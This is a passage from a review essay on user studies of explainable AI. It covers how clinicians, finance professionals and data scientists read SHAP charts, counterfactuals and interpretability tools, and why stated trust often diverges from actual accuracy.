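The calculation assumes that the model and the psychologist make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful for the Danish tool. Kelly and colleagues explain that the correct answer in its training data was whatever treatment the clinic's psychologists had chosen. If psychologists there tend to overlook something, the model has probably learned to overlook it too. If the two made exactly the same mistakes, they would always agree but still be right only 80% of the time. One psychologist said they would trust the tool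 as much as the current system because it used the same data. Using the same data makes the tool likely to agree with the psychologists, but it is no reason to expect the tool to be right when they are wrong.

If a doctor trusts the model only when it agrees with her, it also can't change her decisions. In the example, she and the model disagree about 32% of patients, and each is right about half of those. If she always keeps her own answer, her accuracy stays at 80%. An explanation is most valuable if it helps her work out when to accept the model's answer instead.

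One of the Danish cases shows how this can happen. An invented patient with a fear of heights and bridges had low scores on every questionnaire, so the psychologists found him hard to place. The tool predicted a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed to a question where he had reported having one. Several psychologists had missed this answer. They could check it in his record, which is a much better reason to accept a prediction than that it sounds right.

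Experts still need their prior knowledge to catch nonsensical explanations. The cardiologist, for example, noticed that a counterfactual included a fatal sodium level. Four of the intensive-care clinicians said that a plausible explanation could either support or challenge their view, and one senior doctor said it would make them rethink. Disagreement with an explanation is therefore a good reason to re-examine a case, but experts have little reason to stop checking just because they agree with it.

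The experts often wanted more than agreement. Nine of the 14 in intensive care mentioned evidence that the tool works. The Danish psychologists had no such evidence during the interviews, and some said they would need it. Three of the eight clinicians who discussed trust with Röber and colleagues said they automatically trust a device once it has been tested and approved, just as they trust laboratory results without knowing how the equipment works. Unlike agreement with clinicians, a record of past predictions and outcomes can show whether the tool is right when clinicians are wrong.

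The studies disagree about how much explanations matter. Six of the Australian intensive-care clinicians put accurate predictions ahead of accurate explanations, whereas explanations were central to trust in the Danish study. This may be because the Australian clinicians were looking at correct alerts, while the Danish psychologists had no accuracy figures and so had little besides the explanations to rely on.

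### Which explanations are easy to understand?

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, five infectious-disease specialists and five emergency doctors compared explanations of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. Two of them, one from each specialty, thought aloud, and the researchers timed how long they spent on each explanation.

| Explanation | What the clinician sees | Average viewing time |
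|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Bars that push the prediction towards hospital or home | 17 seconds |
| Bayesian network | A diagram of how the variables depend on one another | 20 to 30 seconds |
| AraucanaXAI | A decision tree fitted to similar cases, which can be read as if-then rules | More than 30 seconds |

The ten clinicians rated SHAP the most understandable and the most helpful for making decisions, and the Bayesian network the least on both counts. When asked to pick the most suitable explanation for each patient, the infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP 72% of the time, while the emergency doctors chose SHAP 44% of the time and AraucanaXAI 36%. The paper describes these figures as shares of clinicians, but 72% of five people isn't a whole number, so they must be shares of the 50 choices each group made.

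The two specialties differed in how understandable they found the Bayesian network (p < 0.001). A standard rank test comparing five people with five can't produce a p-value below about 0.008, so the researchers must have counted each rating separately, even though ten ratings from one doctor aren't independent. No two doctors who rated the same explanations of the same patients reached even moderate agreement. The Bayesian network was also a different model from the one behind the other two explanations, so its low ratings may not be due only to how it was displayed.

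In the think-aloud sessions, the one emergency doctor said the trees resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors already have in their heads, which may explain why emergency doctors liked them. The one infectious-disease specialist missed being able to see the patient. These remarks fit the survey results, but they come from only one doctor in each specialty, and the two also differed in their attitude to AI.

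The viewing times are even weaker evidence. The doctors talked as they looked, and their comments on different explanations sometimes overlapped. A short time may mean that a chart is clear or that the doctor hardly read it. The doctors often skipped the Bayesian network because they didn't understand it, which would have shortened its viewing time. Two sessions are enough to show that a tree can remind an emergency doctor of a flowchart, but not to establish which explanation doctors in general understand best.

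The 11 clinicians in Röber and colleagues' interviews also preferred feature contributions, although they were looking at a toy example. The clinicians found these explanations quick and easy to read, but some distrusted them for the same reason. One called such a simple account of a complex decision almost "not believable", and another asked whether it was really that simple. Two said they already knew this kind of chart, so familiarity could explain some of the preference for SHAP in these studies.

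Counterfactuals took longer to read. One clinician objected that they shift attention from the patient to somebody else, and wondered why the tool had picked that alternative out of so many. Rules seemed closer to how doctors decide, but two of the ten who discussed them worried that a long list would be too complicated to use on the spot.

The heart specialists in the earlier study had the opposite complaint, that a rule was too simple. The complaints probably differed because the displays did. The heart specialists saw one rule with two blood values, whereas Röber and colleagues showed a set of weighted rules that made up the whole model. Neither study shows that doctors like or dislike rules in general.

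Different jobs may also require different explanations. For *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025) interviewed four radiologists and two neurologists about a model for detecting dementia in brain scans. The radiologists preferred short texts naming the abnormal regions, because they write similar reports themselves. Heatmaps were of little use to them for this. The neurologists, who work in a memory clinic, liked a summary showing whether a patient belonged to a group that usually stays stable or one that usually declines. They wanted it limited to three to five key facts.

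Experts can understand an idea without knowing the word for it. Kelly and colleagues defined "confidence" and "uncertainty" at the start of each interview, yet the psychologists kept mixing up the two terms. Most could still read both from the chart, on which a wider shape meant a less certain prediction, so a vocabulary test would have underestimated their understanding. Familiar material can also mislead experts. One psychologist noticed that the bars for different questionnaires shared an axis although their maximum scores differed, so an ordinary anxiety score could look worse than a serious depression score.

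Another psychologist wanted to know why an answer mattered, not just that it did, and said the explanation "doesn't tell the story why the item is important". This request is hard to meet because the model has learned associations between answers and treatments, and any causal story a tool added might be made up.

### Time, missing context and patients

Reading explanations takes time from a clinician's other work. Seven of the 14 intensive-care clinicians wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional, and one said that people use the tools that take the least effort. One Danish psychologist said that screening "needs to go fast", and another expected to look only at the main chart unless the case was unclear.

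Missing information was a more serious complaint. All five Danish psychologists objected that the model ignored what applicants had written in their own words. The questionnaire scores might indicate straightforward depression while the text showed that the person needed help the clinic didn't offer. The psychologists also needed to know whether someone was at risk of suicide. In intensive care, nine of the 14 wanted the tool to use information beyond physiological measurements, such as a patient's history, and Rahman and colleagues suggest including parents' concerns on children's wards. The dementia specialists wanted their tool to account for depression and other illnesses.

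A better explanation can't add information the model never received, but it can make the gap obvious, as when the doctor asked about the drug he started on Tuesday. Developers who hear "I don't trust this explanation" should find out whether the problem is the chart or the data behind it. If a psychologist wants the model to use the applicant's letter, redesigning the chart won't help.

Clinicians sometimes work around a tool's limits. One in the Netherlands said that for an unusually fit 80-year-old, they would enter an age of 70 to see how a fitter patient might respond to treatment. This is a sensible way to explore a tool but a risky basis for treatment, because the model was trained on people's real ages and nobody has tested whether a fit 80-year-old does as well as an average 70-year-old. An interviewer who asked only about the explanation would probably not hear about this workaround.

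Experts also consider how an explanation would affect their conversations with patients. The neurologists liked a display of how ten similar patients had fared over up to six years, because they thought it could help them persuade someone to stop smoking or socialize more. They also feared that it would frighten patients, particularly since nobody can be sure how one person's memory will change. In Röber and colleagues' interviews, two of eight clinicians worried that AI would put distance between them and their patients. Four others weren't concerned, because they would still be in charge of the decision.

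The consequences for patients also limited what the Danish psychologists would let the tool do. Several would let it send clear cases on to an interview, but one said that using it to turn people away would be problematic. Another described how an interview can also do harm, when someone opens up for an hour and is then rejected for a reason they had already given in writing.

### What should clinicians know about a model?

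*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, November 2026) presents a new analysis of 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts developed, evaluated or introduced AI in health care. The interviewer asked clinicians what information they wanted about an AI system and asked the experts what information clinicians should receive. Both groups commented on three kinds of documentation describing a model's purpose, data and performance. Neither group saw explanations of individual predictions.

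The clinicians mainly wanted to know what to do with a model's output, including which patients the model was suitable for, where it was likely to fail, and how much weight to give the output against their own judgement. The AI experts focused more on performance measures and hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training a model.

One expert said doctors know that a higher AUC is better and that 0.5 is no better than chance. (AUC measures how well a model ranks people who have a condition above people who don't.) But the expert thought most doctors assume the figure applies equally to all their patients, when a model may work much better for some groups than others. The experts' figures could answer the clinicians' question if someone broke them down by patient group. Knowing that a model is less reliable for people over 70 might change what a doctor does for her 74-year-old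 patient, and an overall AUC of 0.85 doesn't show that.

The two groups weren't completely opposed. One AI expert wanted clinicians to know all of a model's shortcomings but feared overwhelming them. The clinicians also disagreed among themselves. Some had too little information, while others found what they received too technical. The sample may lean towards enthusiasts, because only eight of the 26 clinicians invited took part, compared with eight of 11 AI experts.

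Mingels and colleagues also report that some participants saw little value in an AI that only repeated a clinician's reasoning using the same variables. This seems to conflict with the finding that experts trust a tool when it agrees with them, but much of the difference comes from what people are asked. When asked whether they trust a tool, they look for signs that it is competent, and agreement seems to be one, but they want a tool to add something when asked whether it is worth having. A developer who gives clinicians only what makes them comfortable could therefore end up with a tool that they trust but don't need.

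Neither explanations nor documentation settled who would be responsible for a mistake. Most of the Dutch clinicians felt unable to assess an AI system themselves, so they depended on its developers and their hospital's review boards. A SHAP chart may help a doctor defend a decision, but a clinician in Röber and colleagues' study separated responsibility from trust, asking how you could feel comfortable answering for a decision "when it's not your own thought".

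### Do the findings hold outside medicine?

Most of the 20 finance professionals in Evite and colleagues' study treated accuracy as a precondition, much as the intensive-care clinicians did, and then wanted explanations that people could understand and use. Time mattered in a similar way. A developer was happy to start a calculation in the evening and collect the result in the morning, but another participant said that customer-service staff wouldn't wait an hour for an answer.

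Regulators had a much larger role than in the medical interviews. A consultant who certifies AI systems said a system without explainability wouldn't get approval. In a bank, an explanation may therefore have to satisfy an auditor who doesn't make the decision being explained. This depends on local rules, since a participant in a less strictly regulated market said regulators there didn't really ask how models worked.

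SHAP was less popular here than in the hospitals. One participant had shown SHAP charts to a business team to explain a credit-scoring model that used data such as app logins and cash-machine withdrawals. The team couldn't understand the charts because it was used to regression coefficients, the fixed weights in a traditional scoring formula. The participant had to describe what the charts showed about how each factor affected the score.

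The contrast could arise because the clinicians had received a video or information sheet about SHAP and were looking at familiar information, such as age and blood results, while the business team had an unfamiliar chart of unfamiliar data. The account of the business team is also second-hand, from someone who presented the charts and not from the people who failed to understand them. Evite and colleagues cite another study in which SHAP increased finance managers' trust. Both results may be right, because people can trust a chart they don't understand.

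Participants in the finance interviews ranked general priorities and described their work, but they didn't judge an explanation of a particular prediction, so the interviews can't show whether bankers also trust explanations that match their own views.

Missing context is a problem in child welfare too. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews and contextual inquiry with workers in an American county who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Their software gives a risk score without reasons. How much they relied on it depended partly on what they knew about a family beyond the model's data, and partly on pressure from their organisation. They also saw that the score predicted a longer-term outcome, while they had to judge whether a child was safe now. Explaining the score wouldn't have removed that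 mismatch, though it might have made it easier to see.

Fact-checkers seem to want something closer to proof. In *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed media fact-checkers, who wanted an automated tool to show how it reached its verdict, point to specific evidence, and indicate where it was uncertain or lacked information, so that they could repeat the check themselves. This is easier for fact-checkers to ask for because they can read the source, whereas a doctor deciding whether to send a nurse can't look up whether the patient will be back within the month.

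## What do ML practitioners do with explanation tools?

A data scientist who doubts a bar on the readmission chart can open the training records, correct any errors and retrain the model. But she will only do this if the chart makes her suspicious, and a 2020 study found that data scientists often weren't suspicious enough.

### Six planted problems

By 2020, SHAP and similar tools were in wide use, but few researchers had watched anyone use them to look for faults. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what goes wrong in their daily work. Five of the six problems they described were with data, such as missing values that had been filled in badly. The sixth was the difficulty of improving a model from only a few examples of its mistakes.

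The researchers then built all six problems into a contextual inquiry with 11 data scientists. Each received a notebook (a document that combines code, charts and text) with 1994 US census records and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five participants had SHAP charts. The other six had a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each feature, so software can draw each effect as a curve. All 11 participants explored the notebook freely and then answered ten questions, six of them aimed at the planted problems.

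| Problem | How the researchers planted it | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed age to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, under two names | 3 of 11 |
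| Arbitrary categories | Cut weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases for debugging | Asked how to improve the model using 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

The paper reports that participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, though the counts in its table give 2.6. They rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 and were fairly confident that the explanations were reasonable (5.0).

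The average overstates how well participants did. Of the 29 times they identified a problem, 18 were in response to the questions about outdated data and debugging, which an experienced data scientist could answer without learning anything from a chart. Asking whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today almost reveals the problem. Participants had 44 chances to identify the four faults hidden in the data and did so 11 times. The scoring was also generous, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests counted as identifying a problem.

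The altered ages produced an obvious spike at 38 in the age chart. One participant said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average ages statistically and concluded that nothing was wrong because the result agreed with SHAP. But the comparison and the chart used the same altered data, so they would have agreed whether or not the ages were right.

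Some participants trusted the tools because other people did. One didn't fully understand SHAP values but reasoned that the tool was popular and must be showing them for a reason. By contrast, two participants made little use of the charts. One of these two noticed that the charts had different scales. Many of the others missed this and so misjudged how much each feature contributed.

Participants worked in single sessions with someone else's data. People may assume that a notebook from researchers contains clean data, and the participants might have examined a model more carefully if they had been responsible for it.

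### A survey with scrambled charts

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. The survey used the same data, models and tools, but participants saw the results of common commands instead of running their own. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the features with the smallest contributions appeared most important, and vice versa. If people trusted the charts blindly, this should have made no difference.

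People who saw scrambled charts were less confident than other participants that the model was reasonable, but about as confident that the explanations were reasonable. They also thought the model was just as ready for use, and were no more likely to voice suspicions.

Many participants seem to have noticed that something was wrong and blamed the model, so the survey didn't find blind trust in the strict sense. Blaming the model was reasonable for someone who didn't know the charts were fake, because an accurate explanation of an absurd model would look absurd too. Their willingness to use the model anyway is harder to defend. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated its readiness above neutral.

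The comparison also has weaknesses. The unscrambled charts came from the same faulty data as in the notebook study, so a careful data scientist should have doubted them too. This may partly explain the lack of a difference between the groups. Participants could also see the model's performance figures, which were good, and at least one based their decision on them. With about 50 people in each group, the survey could also have missed a small difference.

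The researchers asked participants to describe what each axis of the charts represented. For charts of a single prediction, 5.6% accurately described the feature-score axis. More than half didn't understand it at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the correct answers in the data. Many could still read off which feature ranked third, and those who were better at such questions were also more confident in their understanding (a correlation of 0.49), even though few of them knew what the scores meant.

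### Explanations as work between colleagues

In the notebook study, each data scientist worked alone with the charts, which is not how most companies work. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, in fields such as banking, health care and transport. They distinguish three roles. Builders develop the model and connect it to the company's data. Breakers know the subject, the product or the law well enough to find faults in the model. Consumers, such as doctors or loan officers, use its output.

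The interviewees described explaining a model as work they did together over months. Some builders in regulated industries met with auditors before the model existed and wrote a document justifying each feature. Later, builders showed domain experts which features mattered most to check whether the ranking made sense. One consultant said the top features were usually "rather banal things" and that a client might learn something from the fifth or sixth. Bank staff who sell loans wanted explanations that might help them turn a refusal into an approval.

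Explanations also helped builders win over their colleagues. One builder gave internal auditors charts to show their managers, and said the resulting trust gave his team more freedom in choosing models. This is useful if the charts are sound. But a few interviewees implied that merely including an explanation could reassure people, because it looked like diligence. The participant who trusted SHAP because it was popular was similarly reassured.

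These interviews suggest that a company as a whole might miss less than the data scientists in the notebook study did, because the study had no breakers. Someone who handles federal payrolls, for example, would probably have noticed three labels for the same kind of job.

The interviewees were also warier of explanation tools than the notebook participants. Many had tried LIME or SHAP, and they were generally uneasy about them. A data scientist in banking called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed from run to run, and found SHAP more consistent but not necessarily good enough. Perhaps being responsible for models had made these practitioners more cautious. People may also sound more careful when describing their work than they are when doing it, and Hong and colleagues didn't watch anyone work.

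The researchers found participants through acquaintances and referrals, and 17 of the 22 described themselves as data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so most of what the paper reports about breakers and consumers comes from builders. One interviewee, a doctor who builds models, had hesitated to show explanations to clinicians in case they mistook contributions to a prediction for causes. He changed his mind because he believed clinicians know that correcting a patient's heart rate doesn't cure the underlying disease. He may be right, but confirming it would require testing clinicians themselves.

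### What a 40-minute tutorial fixed

If practitioners misread charts because nobody has taught them properly, a tutorial should help. The notebook participants had a printed guide, but it wasn't clear how much of it they had absorbed. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) therefore wrote a 40-minute tutorial with questions throughout to check understanding. It introduced a new kind of explanation they had developed from the older idea of weight of evidence.

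The weight of evidence measures how strongly a piece of evidence e favours a hypothesis h:

woe(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

If fever is twice as common among people with flu as among people without it, fever has a weight of log 2 in favour of flu. To work out how likely flu is, you also need the prior, which is how common flu was before you knew about the fever:

log odds after the evidence = log odds before it + weight of evidence

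Suppose one patient in ten has flu, so the odds are 1 to 9. A fever doubles them to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. If half of all patients have flu, the same fever raises the probability to 67%. The bar for fever would be the same length on both charts, so anyone who ignores the prior will misjudge the probability in at least one case.

The method can also explain a prediction in steps. It might first show why the model predicted a viral disease rather than a bacterial one, and then why it predicted flu rather than another viral disease.

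Ten practitioners with one to 20 years of experience took the tutorial and then thought aloud while using the tool. The model they examined sorted news articles into six categories, such as business and lifestyle. Sessions lasted 1.7 hours on average.

Participants had rated their familiarity with the weight of evidence at 0.9 out of 7, but they generally seem to have learned the main idea from the tutorial. Seven of the ten accurately answered questions about why the model had ruled out certain categories. Those who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give better answers, including people with less machine learning experience.

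Seven of the ten participants struggled with priors, even though participants spent a third of their tutorial time on them, and most ended up ignoring priors or using them wrongly. They still managed the later questions where priors mattered, perhaps because the tool displayed the final probabilities. Two participants did give wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative feature value. For example, an article's negative score for emotional tone can still count in favour of a category.

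More experienced participants were wary of anything that looked automated, including the tool's groups of related features, even though the researchers had made those groups by hand.

Nobody used the tool without the tutorial, so the study can't show how much the tutorial helped. People who spent longer on it may have been more careful throughout. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also didn't plant any faults in the data. Their participants read explanations well, but the notebook participants had mostly failed at the harder task of noticing that a readable chart showed a problem.

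### Do experts use the charts better than novices?

Naqvi and colleagues compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists, after discarding their first round of recruits. Each participant worked in an online notebook containing data on the Titanic's passengers, a model that predicted who survived, several kinds of SHAP chart and a table of counterfactuals. Participants thought aloud as they explored the notebook, and could write their own code. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data, the model and the charts.

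Novices got 80.9% of the questions right and experts 74.2%. Both groups were confident in their answers, averaging 5.95 and 6.1 out of 7.

Naqvi and colleagues attribute the scores to different ways of working rather than to ability. Experts started with the purpose of the data and their own hypotheses. They looked closely at one chart of each kind, skimmed the similar ones and used SHAP mainly to check what they already thought. Several distrusted it because they couldn't see how it calculated its values. One said he would rather "just plot the age distribution". Novices started with the charts. They studied the colours and axes, kept returning to the same charts and remembered the details when answering the questions.

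Both approaches had risks. Several experts blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model, and only two told them apart. Novices tended to treat the charts as the truth and made up stories to fit them. One suggested that first-class passengers on the Titanic survived because they had more lifeboats. Another recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, and thought an individual prediction fitted this pattern. A third correctly read from the charts that women were far more likely to survive.

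Even the preferences differed. Experts liked dense charts and the counterfactual table, which let them draw their own conclusions, while novices preferred simple bars.

This account is believable, but the scores do little to support it. The 11 novices and 12 experts answered ten questions each, and both groups gave 89 correct answers in total. That is an average of 8.1 correct answers per novice and 7.4 per expert. The paper reports no significance test. Given how widely scores varied within each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from an 8-percentage-point lead for experts to a 21-point lead for novices.

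The division into experts and novices is also doubtful. The researchers overrode the 67% cut-off on the AI-knowledge test in rare cases where an interview suggested otherwise. But seven of the 11 novices scored above the cut-off, including one with 93.55%, equal to the best expert, and one expert scored 45%. So eight of the 23 participants were not in the group their test score indicated. An interview may well be a better guide than a test, but then the grouping depends mostly on the researchers' impressions.

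The participants were all 30 or younger and had been in their jobs for at most about five and a half years. The median time in the job was about 16 months for experts and five months for novices, but three experts had six months or less and three novices had more than two years. The study therefore compares people near the start of their careers with people slightly further along.

The questions may also have favoured novices. Many tested how well people could read SHAP charts, and novices had spent more of their session on the SHAP tutorial than experts had (12.1% against 8.7%). An expert who ignored the charts and wrote good code instead might have learned more about the data and still scored lower.

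The 2020 survey is better evidence on this point, because it was much larger. There, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately, which is the opposite of what the Titanic scores suggest. They were also less willing to put the model into use, which does fit the picture of cautious experts. (The survey's researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and Kaur is an author of both studies and of the tutorial study, so the three aren't fully independent.)

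What participants said and did is more useful evidence than the scores. The researchers left the labels "expert" and "novice" out of the first round of coding, which made it harder for them to see only what they expected. However, the paper is inconsistent about some participants. It quotes participant 12 as an example of experts' technical questions and participant 23 among the novices who found the charts "noisy", but its own list of participants labels 12 a novice and 23 an expert. The safest conclusion is that some young data scientists start from the charts and others from their own hypotheses. It is still unclear whether experience moves people from one approach to the other.

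### Explanations written by language models

Participants in the studies so far could look at each chart they needed, but no one could read a separate explanation for each of 100,000 language model outputs. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they judge explanations at this scale. Five worked at large technology companies, and the others were professors or PhD students. Three had never evaluated explanations directly and drew on similar work, such as judging translations or summaries.

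All nine practitioners said that automated judges, often language models, were becoming popular for evaluation. Companies almost always used them by default because human ratings took too long. The academics were more willing to pay for human ratings, and one described collecting them for a small part of the data to compare with the automated scores.

The interviewees were not happy with the scores. One said the most important problem was making sense of them. Another said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it". The Danish psychologists said nearly the same about their screening tool. Agreement is a weak test here too, because it depends on which explanations people check. A practitioner who reads only explanations with low scores may discover that the judge is too harsh, but will never see a bad explanation that it rated highly. A random sample would include explanations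 with high and low scores.

The team then built a tool, also called ExCritique, that scores explanations of a model's answers to questions about images. Its three automated scores measure whether the image supports the explanation's claims, whether the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives, and how many of the relevant objects it mentions. Users can filter thousands of explanations by these scores and see how the tool calculated each score.

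In one example, the model classified the relationship between a cow and a sheep in a picture as symbiotic when the right answer was competitive. The explanation still got a perfect score for relevant objects because it mentioned both animals.

Sixteen people, most of them PhD students, spent ten minutes thinking aloud with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-style display of the same information. They flagged an average of 2.44 possible problems with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet, a difference that was just statistically significant. Nobody checked whether the problems were real, so some of the extra ones could be false alarms. Participants felt they understood the explanations' quality better with ExCritique, but their trust in the automated scores didn't differ significantly between the two.

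The model in this study also chose an answer first and then produced a justification for it. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can fit the answer without reflecting how the model reached it. A practitioner who compares the text with the picture can find false claims about the picture but learns little about how the model works.

### Tools that show a model's internal features

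Other tools try to show those workings directly. Inside a language model, each word or part of a word becomes a long list of numbers, which the model updates layer by layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild these numbers using only a few active units at a time. Researchers hope each unit will correspond to an idea people can recognise, such as sports statistics. They call these units features too, though they are not the inputs shown on a SHAP chart. Collections of these features can be very large, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) presents a tool for browsing millions of them.

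User studies of such tools are rare. According to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), almost all the evidence on how users read interpretability output comes from other methods, mainly those that score the importance of inputs. The paper's tool lets people see which words a model's internal state is closest to at each layer, and copy a state from one prompt into another. For instance, copying a state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum can change the model's answer from Rome to Paris.

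But the people who tested PatchLens weren't practitioners. Before building it, the team held a workshop on the first of these techniques with 13 philosophy graduate students. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of something interesting in their own prompts, but they struggled to draw general conclusions from single observations. The team then compared the finished tool with an existing teaching tool in a study of 61 non-experts, with inconclusive results on what participants learned. The clearest difference was that 21 of the 32 people using PatchLens wrote their own prompts, compared with one of the 29 using the other tool.

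The closest thing to a study of practitioners is a pilot with five PhD students who research interpretability. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave them a tutorial and 30 minutes with SAEfarer, a tool for examining models that sort texts into categories. The model sorted news articles into four topics, and the sparse autoencoder had 6,144 features. SAEfarer can rank these features by how often the model misclassifies the articles in which they are active, so users don't have to look through them all.

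The students liked the rankings but wanted more context. The tool showed one feature at a time, with a few words around the point where that feature was most active. When a feature coincided with many errors, the students couldn't tell from these snippets whether the model or the articles' labels were wrong. Most students also wanted to see every feature that was active in a given text.

Some participants doubted the features themselves. SAEfarer lets users type in a sentence to test their idea of what a feature responds to, but even one of the tool's own snippets might give a different result when pasted in, because words outside the snippet also affect the feature. If a test fails, the user can't be sure whether she misunderstood the feature, left out necessary context or picked a feature with no clear meaning. Kerrigan and colleagues planted no faults in the news model, so the pilot doesn't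 show whether these specialists would have caught more faults than the data scientists did in 2020.

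## Do stated trust and understanding match what people do?

What people say about their trust and understanding often doesn't match what they do. In studies that measure both opinions and decisions, people sometimes prefer one explanation even though they miss more of an AI's mistakes when using it, and the data scientists who are most confident in their answers are sometimes less accurate.

### Judging the fat on a plate

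Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested two common shortcuts. One is to have people predict an AI's output, known as a proxy task, instead of making a decision with its help. The other is to ask people which system they trust or prefer instead of measuring how well they do with it.

The researchers showed people photographs of 24 meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and it was wrong about six meals. For half the meals, the explanation was four similar plates that the AI had put in the same category. For the other half, it was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. The explanations contained clues to the errors. One list, for example, named avocado and bacon when the photograph showed apples and beetroot.

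In the proxy task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 65 people saw the AI's answer with an explanation and made their own decision about the meal.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Real task: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
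| Real task: trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A team that ran only the proxy task would have chosen the similar plates and expected users to like them. If it had run the real task but collected only ratings, it would have chosen the lists, and its users would have missed more errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

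The gap in catching errors rests on only three wrong answers per person for each kind of explanation. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds, because the AI was usually right. People who saw explanations made correct decisions 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's answer, but they did no better than the AI alone, at 75%. People without any AI were right 46% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had little reliable knowledge to check the AI against, much less than a doctor has about her own patient.

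### What the talk explained

To find out why ratings and performance had diverged, the team asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to think aloud during the real task and then interviewed them. Their comments included reasons for trusting the AI, which a trust rating doesn't record. One participant took the similar plates as a sign that the AI "had data backing it up". Another thought that an AI able to recognise steak must know more about its fat than they did.

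People also used the similar plates and the lists differently. One participant often judged the meal first with the similar plates and then used the AI's answer as confirmation, while participants tended to study the lists before deciding. Judging first may make it easier to notice that the AI is wrong, which could explain why the online participants caught more errors with the similar plates.

Many participants said the similar plates made errors easier to spot, but they agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often when they saw the plates. Sometimes they hadn't noticed that the meal differed from the four examples, or they thought it was close enough.

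Surprisingly, eight of the 11 participants preferred the similar plates, which matches the results of the proxy task rather than those of the real task they were doing. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made people pay more attention to the explanations, although researchers disagree about how far thinking aloud changes thinking. Chance is unlikely to be the reason, because if only 37% of people prefer the similar plates, a random group of 11 would include eight or more of them about 2% of the time. But graduate students in a laboratory differ from paid online workers in other ways, and no comparable group of students did the task in silence. Preferences that people state while thinking aloud may therefore not last when they work normally.

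### Settling for "good enough"

The data scientists who overlooked planted faults in 2020 all had explanation tools, so nobody could tell whether they would have done better without them. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues made that comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They registered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data, so they couldn't pick the most flattering comparisons after seeing the results.

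The researchers divided 119 machine-learning practitioners among five set-ups, all using the same census data and two of the 2020 faults. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which feature they would remove or why the model had misclassified someone.

| Set-up | People | Average minutes | Mental effort (1–7) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code, no explanation tool | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 59% |
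| Charts from a generalized additive model | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 42% |
| Microsoft's interactive Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 41% |
| Google's interactive What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 42% |

According to the paper's abstract, people with tools were 17% less accurate. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about two correct answers out of five instead of three.

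Kaur and colleagues explain the result through bounded rationality, an idea associated with Herbert Simon. People have limited time and attention, so they often stop at the first answer that seems good enough. A chart gives them one immediately. People without a tool had to read documentation and write code, which kept them looking at the data for longer. The researchers had hoped that interactive tools would encourage exploration, but people with those tools were just as quick and inaccurate.

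Participants' written comments showed a difference that did not appear in the scores. People with static charts felt that they understood everything quickly and that the charts confirmed what they already thought. People with interactive tools called them "stressful" and "burdensome", and some used them only to support their own assumptions. A simpler interface might help people using the interactive tools, but it would not help those with static charts.

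Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. More confident people tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.25), while people who suspected errors in the data and model tended to be more accurate (0.30). Both correlations are weak, and the researchers treat them as ideas for future work.

The drop in accuracy is better supported than the "good enough" explanation for it. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would have scored 40%, and the groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%. People with tools picked one of the three options written to look plausible 60% of the time, which is also what guessing would produce. Some may have just clicked through, since everyone who finished got the same $25 gift card. The group without tools had the same reward and did better, so the tools probably made a difference, either by supplying a good-enough answer or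 by making it easier to rush. The time difference is also uncertain, because times in the group without tools varied enormously and a few very slow people could have raised the average.

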